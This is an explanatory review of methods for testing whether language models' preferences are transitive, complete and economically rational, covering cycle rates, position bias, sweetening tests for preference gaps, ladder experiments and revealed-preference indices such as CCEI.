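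The team numbered the questions within each category and compared only questions with the same number. This gave 20 groups of ten questions, with 45 pairs in each group and 900 pairs overall. The other experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The team compared 180 tasks from nine industry sectors in the same way, which gave 720 pairs. The team cut off work on the chosen task after 300 tokens, without warning the model before it chose.

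On the Quora questions, the cycle rate fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 between the logarithm of the cycle rate and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Decisiveness rose with capability, with correlations of 0.51 on Quora and 0.55 on GDPval. Repeating the analysis with six other measures, including release date and scores on a difficult science exam, gave correlations with the Quora cycle rate from −0.64 to −0.82, so the trend does not depend on the choice of index.

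The design appears to give one answer per pair, so every slip counts in full towards the cycle rate, as in the *q*(1 − *q*) example. The choice of questions also lowers the cycle rate for a model that chooses inconsistently. Models almost always preferred the leisure questions, and three options can't form a cycle if one beats the other two. Each group contains 120 sets of three questions, 36 of which include the leisure question. A model that always picked leisure and tossed a coin otherwise would have a cycle rate of 17.5%, compared with 25% if it tossed a coin for every pair.

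### Position bias

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Wang and colleagues measured this with a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but uses a logistic curve. It gives the probability of choosing option *i*, when *i* comes first, as

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ* + α)))

Here β*ᵢ* and β*ⱼ* are the values of the two options, and α is the advantage of coming first. The team reports α in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. A bias of 200 points means the model picks the favoured position about 76% of the time when the options are otherwise equal. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on GDPval, or odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first task.

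The team removed this bias when computing decisiveness but not when counting cycles. Because the order of the options was random, a model that always chose the first one would in effect choose at random, and its expected cycle rate would be 25% whatever it preferred. To check how much this mattered, the team dropped every model with a bias of at least 200 points in either direction and recalculated the correlations between cycle rate and capability.

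| Data | Models | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Quora, without strongly biased models | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| GDPval, without strongly biased models | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

After the filter, the linear trend remains on Quora, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is no longer significant. On GDPval no significant trend remains. Before the filter, the linear correlation on GDPval ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across the six other capability measures. Five of the seven models that the filter removed from GDPval scored below 25 on the Intelligence Index, which is low for this sample. Much of the original trend may therefore have come from weak models whose choices depended more on position than on the tasks.

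The filtered result doesn't rule out the trend, however. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.35, which includes both a strong trend and none. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. On Quora, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 200 points with a standard error of 23, so a slightly different set of answers could have kept it in the sample.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, arguing that the choices are incoherent whether cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how orderly a model's choices will be in use, but it is less convincing as a claim about transitivity. A model could have a fully transitive ranking of the tasks and still produce cycles because the order of the options affects its choices, which is a failure of invariance (giving the same answer when only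 irrelevant features change).

Asking in both orders and averaging, as Mazeika and colleagues did, does not solve the problem by itself. A model that always answers "A" then has a choice probability of 50% on every pair, which they interpret as indifference, and putting 50% into the cycle formula gives 25% again. Position bias could therefore also contribute to the 2025 trend, especially since they found that order effects were rarer in larger models.

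Reasoning before answering may explain part of the newer trend toward fewer cycles. Models that wrote out their reasoning, always or when they judged it useful, had an average position bias of 94 points on Quora and 101 on GDPval, compared with 230 and 417 for models that answered without reasoning. The reasoning models were also more capable, with an average Intelligence Index score of about 42, compared with 26 for the others. An experimenter could test the effect of reasoning by giving the same model the same pairs with reasoning on and off.

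## Telling incomplete preferences from indifference

A model that picks each of two options half the time may value them equally, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret an even split. It may instead have a preferential gap. Or it may have a small preference that is hidden by variation between runs in how much it values each option. Philosophers distinguish indifference from a gap by slightly improving one option, and researchers can test models the same way.

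### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's 1986 example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

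Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and the legal career with slightly higher pay A+. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between A and B and strictly prefers A+ to A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, contradicting the strict preference for A+ over A. So an indifferent chooser must strictly prefer A+ to B. Someone who strictly prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B has a preferential gap between A and B.

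*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes incomplete preferences using an improved version of each option. The chooser prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. In Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the options are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one doesn't settle the choice.

### From the argument to a test

To run the test on a model, an experimenter first finds two options, A and B, that the model picks equally often when each is presented first in half the trials. The experimenter then finds a sweetener that makes the model pick A+ over A, say, 95% of the time, and does the same for B. Finally, the experimenter compares A+ with B and B+ with A. The table shows the expected results under three explanations of the even split.

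| Explanation | A+ over A | A+ over B | B+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with separate noise of equal size on each option | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Preferential gap, settled by a coin toss | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal average values, with large noise shared by an option and its sweetened version | 95% | 54% | 54% |

Shared noise can easily arise when a model reasons before it answers. It may focus on the security of a legal career in some runs and the pleasures of music in others, so the value of A relative to B varies from run to run. The pay rise adds about the same small amount each time. The variation cancels out when the model compares A+ with A, because it affects both, but not when the model compares A+ with B. If the standard deviation of the difference between the careers is ten times the value of the pay rise, the model chooses A+ over B with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%.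 Twenty answers per pair are too few to distinguish that from the 50% of a chooser with a gap.

Fitting a random utility model to the answers doesn't solve the problem. The Thurstonian model has no parameter for a gap, so it treats a 50/50 split between A and B as equal means. If A+ then beats B only 54% of the time, the model will fit that result by giving B a large variance, so the gap will look like noise in B.

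Sweetening B as well rules out that explanation. If A+ beats A more reliably than it beats B, B's variance must be larger than A's. If B+ also beats B more reliably than it beats A, A's variance must be larger than B's, which is a contradiction. So a model with independent noise can't fit a chooser who shows both patterns. A model with shared noise still can, because the noise affects A and A+ together and B and B+ together.

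Larger sweeteners provide more information. In the shared-noise example, A+ beats B 54% of the time with one pay rise, 69% with a rise five times as large, and 84% with one ten times as large. A chooser who tosses a coin whenever there is a gap in their preferences would stay at 50% until the improvement was large enough for them to prefer A+. It takes about 1,200 independent answers to distinguish 54% from 50% reliably, but only about 50 to distinguish 69% from 50%.

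Even so, one kind of gap would go undetected. As Doody explains, some decision theories represent a gap as a set of utility functions, some of which rank one option higher and some the other. If a chooser settles each forced choice by drawing one of these functions at random, the choices could match the shared-noise pattern exactly, and no number of forced choices would distinguish the two explanations.

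The test also misses preference gaps that a model settles by a fixed habit. A model with no preference between A and B might always pick the option with the shorter description. Its choices would split 100/0, so the experimenter would never select the pair for sweetening.

### Allowing answers other than A or B

Letting the model answer "equally good" or "I can't rank these" instead of choosing would help distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. A single "no preference" answer isn't enough, because it fits both. Even with separate answers, the results depend on the model using the words as the experimenter intends.

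A more behavioural test comes from research on people. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a proposal to infer that someone's preferences are incomplete when they will pay a small amount to postpone a decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option will do. It is less clear what a model would gain by postponing, especially if every question starts a fresh conversation.

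Economists have also designed experiments to detect indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 participants 50 menus of gift cards and let them choose as many items as they liked from each. One menu, drawn at random, determined the reward. Participants who had chosen every item on it received one at random, so choosing everything was risky unless they valued all the items equally. Those who had chosen only some items picked their reward at the end, and lost money if they switched to an item they had not chosen.

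For 100 of the 138 participants, removing at most 15 of the 50 choices left choices that fitted a utility function. Of these 100, 83% had at least one indifference. But the design assumes that participants have complete preferences, so it can't show whether someone who chose two items was indifferent between them or had no preference relation between them at all. Gerasimou excluded three further participants who chose everything every time, because their choices carried no information about their preferences.

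GPT-4o did something similar when it had a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that, in forced choices, it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it about the same 11 countries using two scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country, while the five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both orders, three times each.

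GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, giving all 11 countries the same score. Khan and colleagues interpret this as valuing lives equally and argue that the forced format produced the apparent hierarchy. They averaged ratings, however, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from fitted utility curves in the original study.

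The result is good evidence against treating a forced ranking of countries as a stable preference, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o values lives in different countries equally. Its preferences could instead be incomplete, or training could have taught it to avoid ranking nationalities whenever the format allows. A sweetening test would help. Given 101 lives in one country and 100 in another, an indifferent chooser should pick the 101, whichever country they are in. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference", equal valuation would be a poor explanation. The forced choices still matter despite the neutral answer, because a system that has to allocate a scarce resource can't always decline.

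A study of a different ability suggests that a neutral option can itself distort the answers. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models other agents' preferences and asked questions that the information sometimes left open. For example, if we know only that Anna prefers tea to coffee and juice to coffee, we can't tell whether she prefers tea to juice. The models did much worse on open questions than on questions with a definite answer, and in several settings they almost never recognized that a question was open.

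When comparing bundles of items, all four models tended to favour the bundle with the single best item, even against a bundle of 20 others. In comparisons between single items, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave a definite answer when the preferences they were given didn't settle the question. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often made the opposite mistake and overlooked a chain of preferences that did settle it. Adding the answer option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognize open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the information was sufficient.

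These tests measure reasoning and don't show whether the models' own preferences are complete. Anna may have a firm preference between tea and juice that nobody has mentioned, and a model could answer every question about her correctly whether or not its own preferences had gaps. But the study suggests that sweetening tests that offer a neutral answer should include pairs with an obvious winner, to check that the model doesn't choose the neutral answer there too.

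### Seven-step ladders

Ajayi and colleagues extended sweetening from one small improvement to a series of them. They selected outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had compiled and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. A ladder might, for instance, run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The team then used GPT-5.5 as a judge to screen 146 ladders. To survive, a ladder had to meet these conditions:

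- The judge picked the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons.
- The judge recovered the exact order of all seven steps from a shuffled list.
- The judge did not find strong evidence that four or more of the six improvements changed something other than the intended property.

One hundred ladders remained. The last condition was lenient because it excluded only ladders that failed the check. Of the 146 ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed, and 115 gave inconclusive results.

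Each model first compared the steps of a ladder with each other. The team then paired every step with 30 fixed comparison statements and asked the model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose the ladder statement over one comparison statement, from the ladder's worst step to its best. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 48%.

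Across 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two, models picked the better step within a ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but average strict monotonicity was only 59.5%. The table covers the six models tested with reasoning both off and on. Its last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

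| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
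| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini did better than the larger Standard model whether reasoning was on or off. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), roughly matched Standard with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that this kind of consistency does not emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the smaller model's choices more orderly.

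They also conclude that reasoning helps more than scale. Reasoning raised the score by 33 points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for Standard. The gains were much smaller for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM's score fell by about 9 points. The GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning had a limit of 150 or 200 output tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models, so "reasoning on" may not mean the same thing in every row.

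### What strict monotonicity rewards

A flat curve passes because it never falls. A model that always picks the option listed first would choose the ladder statement 50% of the time at every step, so all 3,000 of its curves would pass. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would pass on fewer than one in 500 curves, because its observed rates would vary by chance from step to step. The first model would score 100% and the second about 0%, even though neither has any preference about the options.

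A flat curve can also be reasonable. If the comparison statement is that millions of people escape poverty, a chooser may prefer it to every version of a generator. Strict monotonicity can't distinguish this preference from ignoring the options.

This matters for Opus 4.6, which has the highest score in the table and also the flattest curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fall, but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend. So at least 22% of its curves passed without evidence that it responded to the improvements. When it compared steps directly, it chose the better one 98.2% of the time, so it evidently could tell them apart. Its choices against outside statements may have depended mostly on the topic.

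Flatter curves may also explain part of the gain from reasoning. In all six models, turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a significant trend. If reasoning makes a model more likely to choose the same topic at every step, its curves will fall less often even if its ranking has not improved.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect and can make an orderly chooser fail. Suppose the example of a passing curve above, which rises from 10% to 90%, shows the chooser's true probabilities. With 20 independent answers per step, the observed curve would drop at least once about 60% of the time.

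However, the answers in this experiment were probably far from independent. At temperature 0, the 20 trials provide little more information than one answer in each order. This setting reduces random variation, but a model close to 50/50 can still switch between 0% and 100% when the wording changes slightly. The trend test also treats the trials as independent, so it finds trends too readily. Ajayi and colleagues take win rates near 0 or 1 as a sign that models commit decisively, but at this temperature even a weak preference would produce such rates.

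The team acknowledges that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for models to distinguish, so some falls may come from the ladders themselves. An accuracy of 97.3% means about one wrong answer among the 42 direct comparisons for each ladder. Twelve of those comparisons involve neighbouring steps, and if all the errors occurred there, models would misorder neighbours about 9% of the time. The team's paper defines a resampling check for noise and a count of statistically significant falls, but its results tables include neither.

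Even a real fall does not necessarily mean that preferences are intransitive. Suppose a model picks the fourth step over a comparison statement, picks that statement over the fifth step, and prefers the fifth step to the fourth. If each choice reflects a strict preference, they form a cycle. But because the format forces a choice, the same answers could also come from a model that has a gap between the ladder and the comparison statement, settles those two choices arbitrarily, and strictly prefers only the fifth step to the fourth.

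Gaps in preferences would be most plausible on contested subjects, and the paper reports low scores on two of them. With reasoning on, religion averaged 43% and personal freedom 39%, compared with 89% for life and species. But these categories contain only one, three and four ladders respectively, so the difference could easily come from the particular statements used.

The experiment shows that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes misses many reversals. It is much weaker evidence of which model has more orderly preferences, because flat curves, near-ties and gaps all affect the score. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1, with a neutral answer available and flat curves reported separately, would make the models easier to compare.

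### Whether a gap is a fault

Lowering a model's score for a gap in its preferences assumes that those preferences ought to be complete. Some philosophers would accept this assumption because they think options are always comparable. On one view, the lawyer and the clarinettist only seem hard to rank because we don't know enough about the two lives. John Broome and others argue that "better than" is vague, so there may be no definite fact about whether one career is better or the two are equally good.

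When outcomes are uncertain, gaps also create a conflict that a chooser without gaps doesn't face. In a puzzle that Doody takes from Hare, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the skiing holiday and which contains the beach holiday. Someone then adds $20 to one box. Both boxes offer the same chances of each holiday, so the extra $20 seems to be a decisive reason to take that box. But however the coin landed, a chooser with a gap has no preference between the boxes' actual contents, which suggests that either choice is acceptable.

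Some also object that gaps in preferences make an agent exploitable. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody holds that agents with incomplete preferences are already vulnerable to money pumps, though this depends on how they handle a series of offers.

On the other side, Doody points out that decision theorists have often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience without defending it as a requirement of rationality. He thinks preference gaps are common, and he uses the puzzle of the boxes to classify decision theories by the plausible principle each one gives up. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If she is right, someone who declines to rank the two careers may be responding correctly to their value.

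The case for requiring complete preferences in general therefore looks weak, and a gap should not lower a model's score unless the researcher can say what harm it does. The harm depends on what the model does when it has no preference. An assistant helping someone choose between law and music can describe both careers and leave the decision to the user. But if an agent working alone has to pick one of two options it can't rank, its choice may depend on the order in which they appear.

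## Rationality indices from consumer economics

Economists test whether people's spending choices are consistent with each other, and since 2023 researchers have given the same tests to language models. The model repeatedly divides a budget between goods at different prices, rather than picking one of two outcomes. The theory assumes that more of a good is always better, so nobody has to judge whether one option improves on another, as someone must in the ladder experiments.

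### What purchases reveal

Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Bundle (apples, pears) | Cost at Monday's prices (1, 2) | Cost at Tuesday's prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's purchase (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday's purchase (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

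On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 8 and spent the other 2 on more fruit. Since more is better, buying Monday's bundle reveals that the shopper strictly prefers it to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference, so no utility function that rises with quantity can fit both purchases.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts. Buying bundle *x* reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if *y* would have cost no more, and a strict preference if *y* would have cost less. Revealed preferences form a chain when, for example, *x* is preferred to *y* and *y* to *z*. GARP requires that if a chain leads from *x* to *z*, the purchase of *z* does not reveal a strict preference for *z* over *x*.

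According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Samuelson introduced a weaker axiom in 1938, and Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, then showed what the full condition achieves. A finite list of purchases fits some continuous, concave utility function that rises with quantity if and only if the list satisfies GARP. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units don't become more valuable as the quantity grows.)

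The theorem also provides a way to construct the function. For each purchase *t*, we look for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of one more unit of money, such that for every other purchase *s*

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*)

In the fruit example, this requires Tuesday's utility minus Monday's to be at most −2 times Monday's λ, and Monday's utility minus Tuesday's to be at most −2 times Tuesday's λ. The two differences add up to zero, but their upper limits add up to a negative number, so no solution exists.

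Some sets of purchases, like this one, fit no utility function that rises with quantity, so the test avoids the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

### Four ways to score a violation

A single careless purchase can break GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. The most widely used measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). To compute it, we multiply every budget by the same number *e*, between 0 and 1, then check which other bundles the chooser could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest *e* that leaves no violations. In the fruit example, each alternative cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so the conflict remains for any *e* above 0.8 and the CCEI is 0.8.

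Varian's index uses a separate multiplier for each budget and measures the smallest overall reduction that removes the violations. In the shopper's case, cutting one budget to just under 0.8 of its size is enough, and the other can stay the same. Averaging the multipliers gives an index of 0.9.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that together satisfy GARP. Dropping either of the two fruit purchases leaves a single purchase, which can't violate GARP on its own, so the index is 1/2. Gerasimou's gift-card study used the same idea, removing choices until the rest fitted a utility function.

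The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the violations. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle on the day it costs 8 and sell it to the shopper on the day it costs 10. As Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, defines it, the index for a cycle is this profit divided by the chooser's total spending in the cycle:

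MPI = ((10 − 8) + (10 − 8)) / (10 + 10) = 4/20 = 0.2

Economists calculate this from past purchases, so nobody has to offer the chooser a sequence of trades. When purchases contain several cycles, economists usually take the mean or median across them. That can be slow, because 25 purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of ten purchases each, so Kader proposes estimating the average from a random sample of cycles.

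### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) prefers to read the fruit shopper's CCEI of 0.8 as meaning that there is a utility function by which the shopper could never have done better while spending 20% less. Many economists would say that the shopper wastes 20% of their money. Echenique objects that waste implies the shopper could have reached the same well-being for less, and no utility function fits these purchases exactly.

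One of his examples also has two purchases and a CCEI of 0.8. With both budgets scaled to 10, the alternative bundle would have cost 5 on one occasion and 8 on the other. The CCEI depends only on the 8, because cutting the link from that purchase is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index adds both gaps, 5 and 2, and divides by the total spending of 20. This gives 0.35, compared with 0.2 for the fruit shopper.

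The CCEI also doesn't reflect how often a chooser is inconsistent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes it as taking the worst budget, whereas other measures add up the losses across budgets. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each make ten purchases. The first spends 10% of the budget on the first good nine times and 90% once, while the second alternates between 10% and 90%. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index is 0.9 for the first shopper and 0.5 for the second. The averaged version of Varian's index separates them less, at 0.96 and 0.90.

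The CCEI can even give a higher score to a shopper whose preferences are less steady. In an example with four goods, Echenique moves a shopper's two sets of spending shares further apart, and the CCEI rises from about 0.42 towards 0.50. He says that Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank models by these scores.

Exact ties cause a smaller problem. Suppose that on Tuesday the shopper instead spends 11 on 4 apples and 3 pears. This bundle would have cost exactly 10 on Monday, so the two purchases still violate GARP, but any cut to Monday's budget, however small, removes the violation. The CCEI is therefore 1. The money pump index is 3/21, or 0.14, but it falls to 0 if the shopper buys slightly more fruit on Tuesday. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids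 this problem if the chooser spends the whole budget and decides each purchase separately, because exact ties then have probability zero.

### How often random spending passes

A test's usefulness is limited by its power, which is its ability to detect a chooser who has no consistent preferences. Researchers usually check power by simulating choosers who pick a random point on each budget line (the set of bundles that use up the budget) and counting how many violate GARP.

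The fruit example has very little power. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears, and a violation requires the shopper to buy fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ pears on Tuesday. One third of each day's budget line meets that day's condition, so random spending violates GARP with probability 1/9 and passes 89% of the time. Its average CCEI is about 0.98, which would look excellent in reported results. If the budget changed but prices did not, the lines would never cross and nobody could fail.

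Using more budgets makes the test better at detecting random choice, because each added pair of budgets is another chance for choices to conflict. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets, which form 300 pairs, and 99.9% of its simulated random choosers violated GARP.

That result rules out random spending, but passing can still be easy for a chooser who follows a simple rule. With two goods, each answer is a single number, the share of the budget spent on the first good, and the chooser passes if this share moves with prices in an orderly way. Checking longer chains also adds nothing with two goods, because any cycle of purchases includes two that conflict directly. With three or more goods, purchases can pass every pairwise comparison and still fail through a chain. Andrews suggests that GARP tests may be more demanding in such settings,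 and says that data is much easier to gather from language models than from people.

A chooser can get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as spending half the budget on each good. Following this rule means buying 5 apples and 2.5 pears at Monday's prices, and 2.5 apples and 5 pears at Tuesday's. At any prices, the rule maximizes the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, so it satisfies GARP on every possible set of budgets and has a CCEI of 1. Buying equal quantities of both goods, or spending everything on whichever is cheaper, also satisfies GARP and has a CCEI of 1. A two-line program could follow any of these rules with no information about what the goods are, so a high score does not show that the chooser weighed anything.

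### GPT-3.5 in four domains

Chen and colleagues ran the first study of this kind on a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods, and each score came from 25 tasks at different prices. The goods differed across four domains:

- **Risk:** two assets with uncertain payoffs
- **Time:** a reward today and a reward in a month
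- **Social:** a payment to the chooser and a payment to a stranger
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes

The team repeated each set of 25 tasks 100 times at temperature 0, for 10,000 tasks in all. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned each person to the original version or one of two variations.

The first variation kept the same budgets but stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The second had the model choose the best of 11 bundles from each budget line.

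| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation (of 100) | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in every domain. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 barely changed the scores, which exclude invalid answers, but the share of invalid answers rose to 4.7% and 9.8% respectively. Telling the model to act as someone of a particular age, gender, education or ethnicity had no significant effect on the scores.

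Both variations sharply lowered GPT-3.5's scores. Some of the drop with 11 options could occur because a consistent chooser's favourite bundle may not be on the menu. But people's scores fell less than the model's under both variations, so the limited menu can't explain the whole drop. GPT-3.5 would rank above people in a comparison based on the original wording alone, but the order might well reverse with restated prices.

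It is also unclear from the model's fitted preferences whether it was responding to the goods at all. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with two main parameters, the weight on one of the goods (α) and how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper one (ρ). For people, α ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 across the four domains and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98. For GPT-3.5, both parameters stayed close to 0.5 in every domain, so it appears to have made much the same trade-off between itself and a stranger as between meat and tomatoes.

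When α and ρ are both exactly 0.5, the chooser spends twice as much on a good that costs half as much. In the original wording, "1 point = X units", this means dividing the points in proportion to the numbers in the question. If GPT-3.5 did something like this, restating the prices would have inverted the numbers and led it to buy roughly equal quantities whatever the prices. The relation between price and quantity did nearly disappear in the risk and time domains.

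This conjecture is incomplete, because buying equal quantities satisfies GARP, yet the scores fell. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model may fall back on the common phrase "50-50 split" when the wording is unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation either, because always splitting the points equally would have produced a perfect score.

### Four models and two formats

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models, two large (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) and two small (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Each model completed 100 runs of 25 tasks at its default temperature, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The last row of the table gives the human averages from 2023.

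| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People | 0.980 | 0.967 |

Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt lowered the scores of the two small models, Llama and Qwen, but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Replacing free answers with a list of 21 options also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen.

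Each model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so it could keep following whatever rule it had started with. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model continues a pattern. Using a fresh conversation for every task would be a stricter test of stable preferences.

### Budgets for moral questions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applies the same theory to ethics. Seror asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered freely in the first round, then had to choose from 100 sets of five answers in each of 160 further rounds.

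The sets work like bundles on a budget line. In one kind of round, each point of agreement with the first statement counts as 2, each point on the others counts as 1, and the total must be 12. A model could answer 2 to everything, or lower its first answer to 1 and raise its second to 4. Other rounds weight a different statement more heavily, or count some answers down from 5 instead of up from 0, because more agreement isn't always better, as more of a good is assumed to be.

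With only 100 options to choose from, even a consistent chooser might be forced into violations. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same options. This comparison accounts for the test's power, because a score counts as high only if random choosers seldom reach it.

Seven of the 39 models passed by beating at least 95% of the random choosers. If every model chose at random, about two would be expected to pass, so the result suggests some real consistency in a minority of models. Seror emphasizes that each major provider had at least one model that passed. The 32 failures are hard to interpret. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, an extreme case of position bias. Comparing 100 lists of five numbers is also demanding, and a model may fail at it without having inconsistent views on honesty or privacy.

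### Role prompts and training

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. A developer could generate budget problems automatically, compute the CCEI of a model's answers, and penalize the model by 1 − CCEI. No human would have to label the answers as good or bad. By Afriat's theorem, GARP is both necessary and sufficient for utility maximization, so purchases that satisfy it would also pass any other test of utility maximization on the same data. Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index for training because it changes smoothly as the choices change.

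A model could reduce the penalty to zero by learning to spend half on each good. Andrews accepts the general point that satisfying the axioms doesn't make a model's goals good, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. He suggests varying the setting from groceries to pensions, and using several descriptions of the same problem so that inconsistencies between them count as violations. Comparing descriptions would detect a model that responds to the numbers in the prompt, but not one that always divides its budget equally.

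He also recommends keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, citing *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025), which gave the budget tasks to OpenAI's o1-mini with different role prompts. The average CCEI was 0.916 without a specialist role, but 0.298 for an "economist" and 0.127 for a "biotechnology expert".

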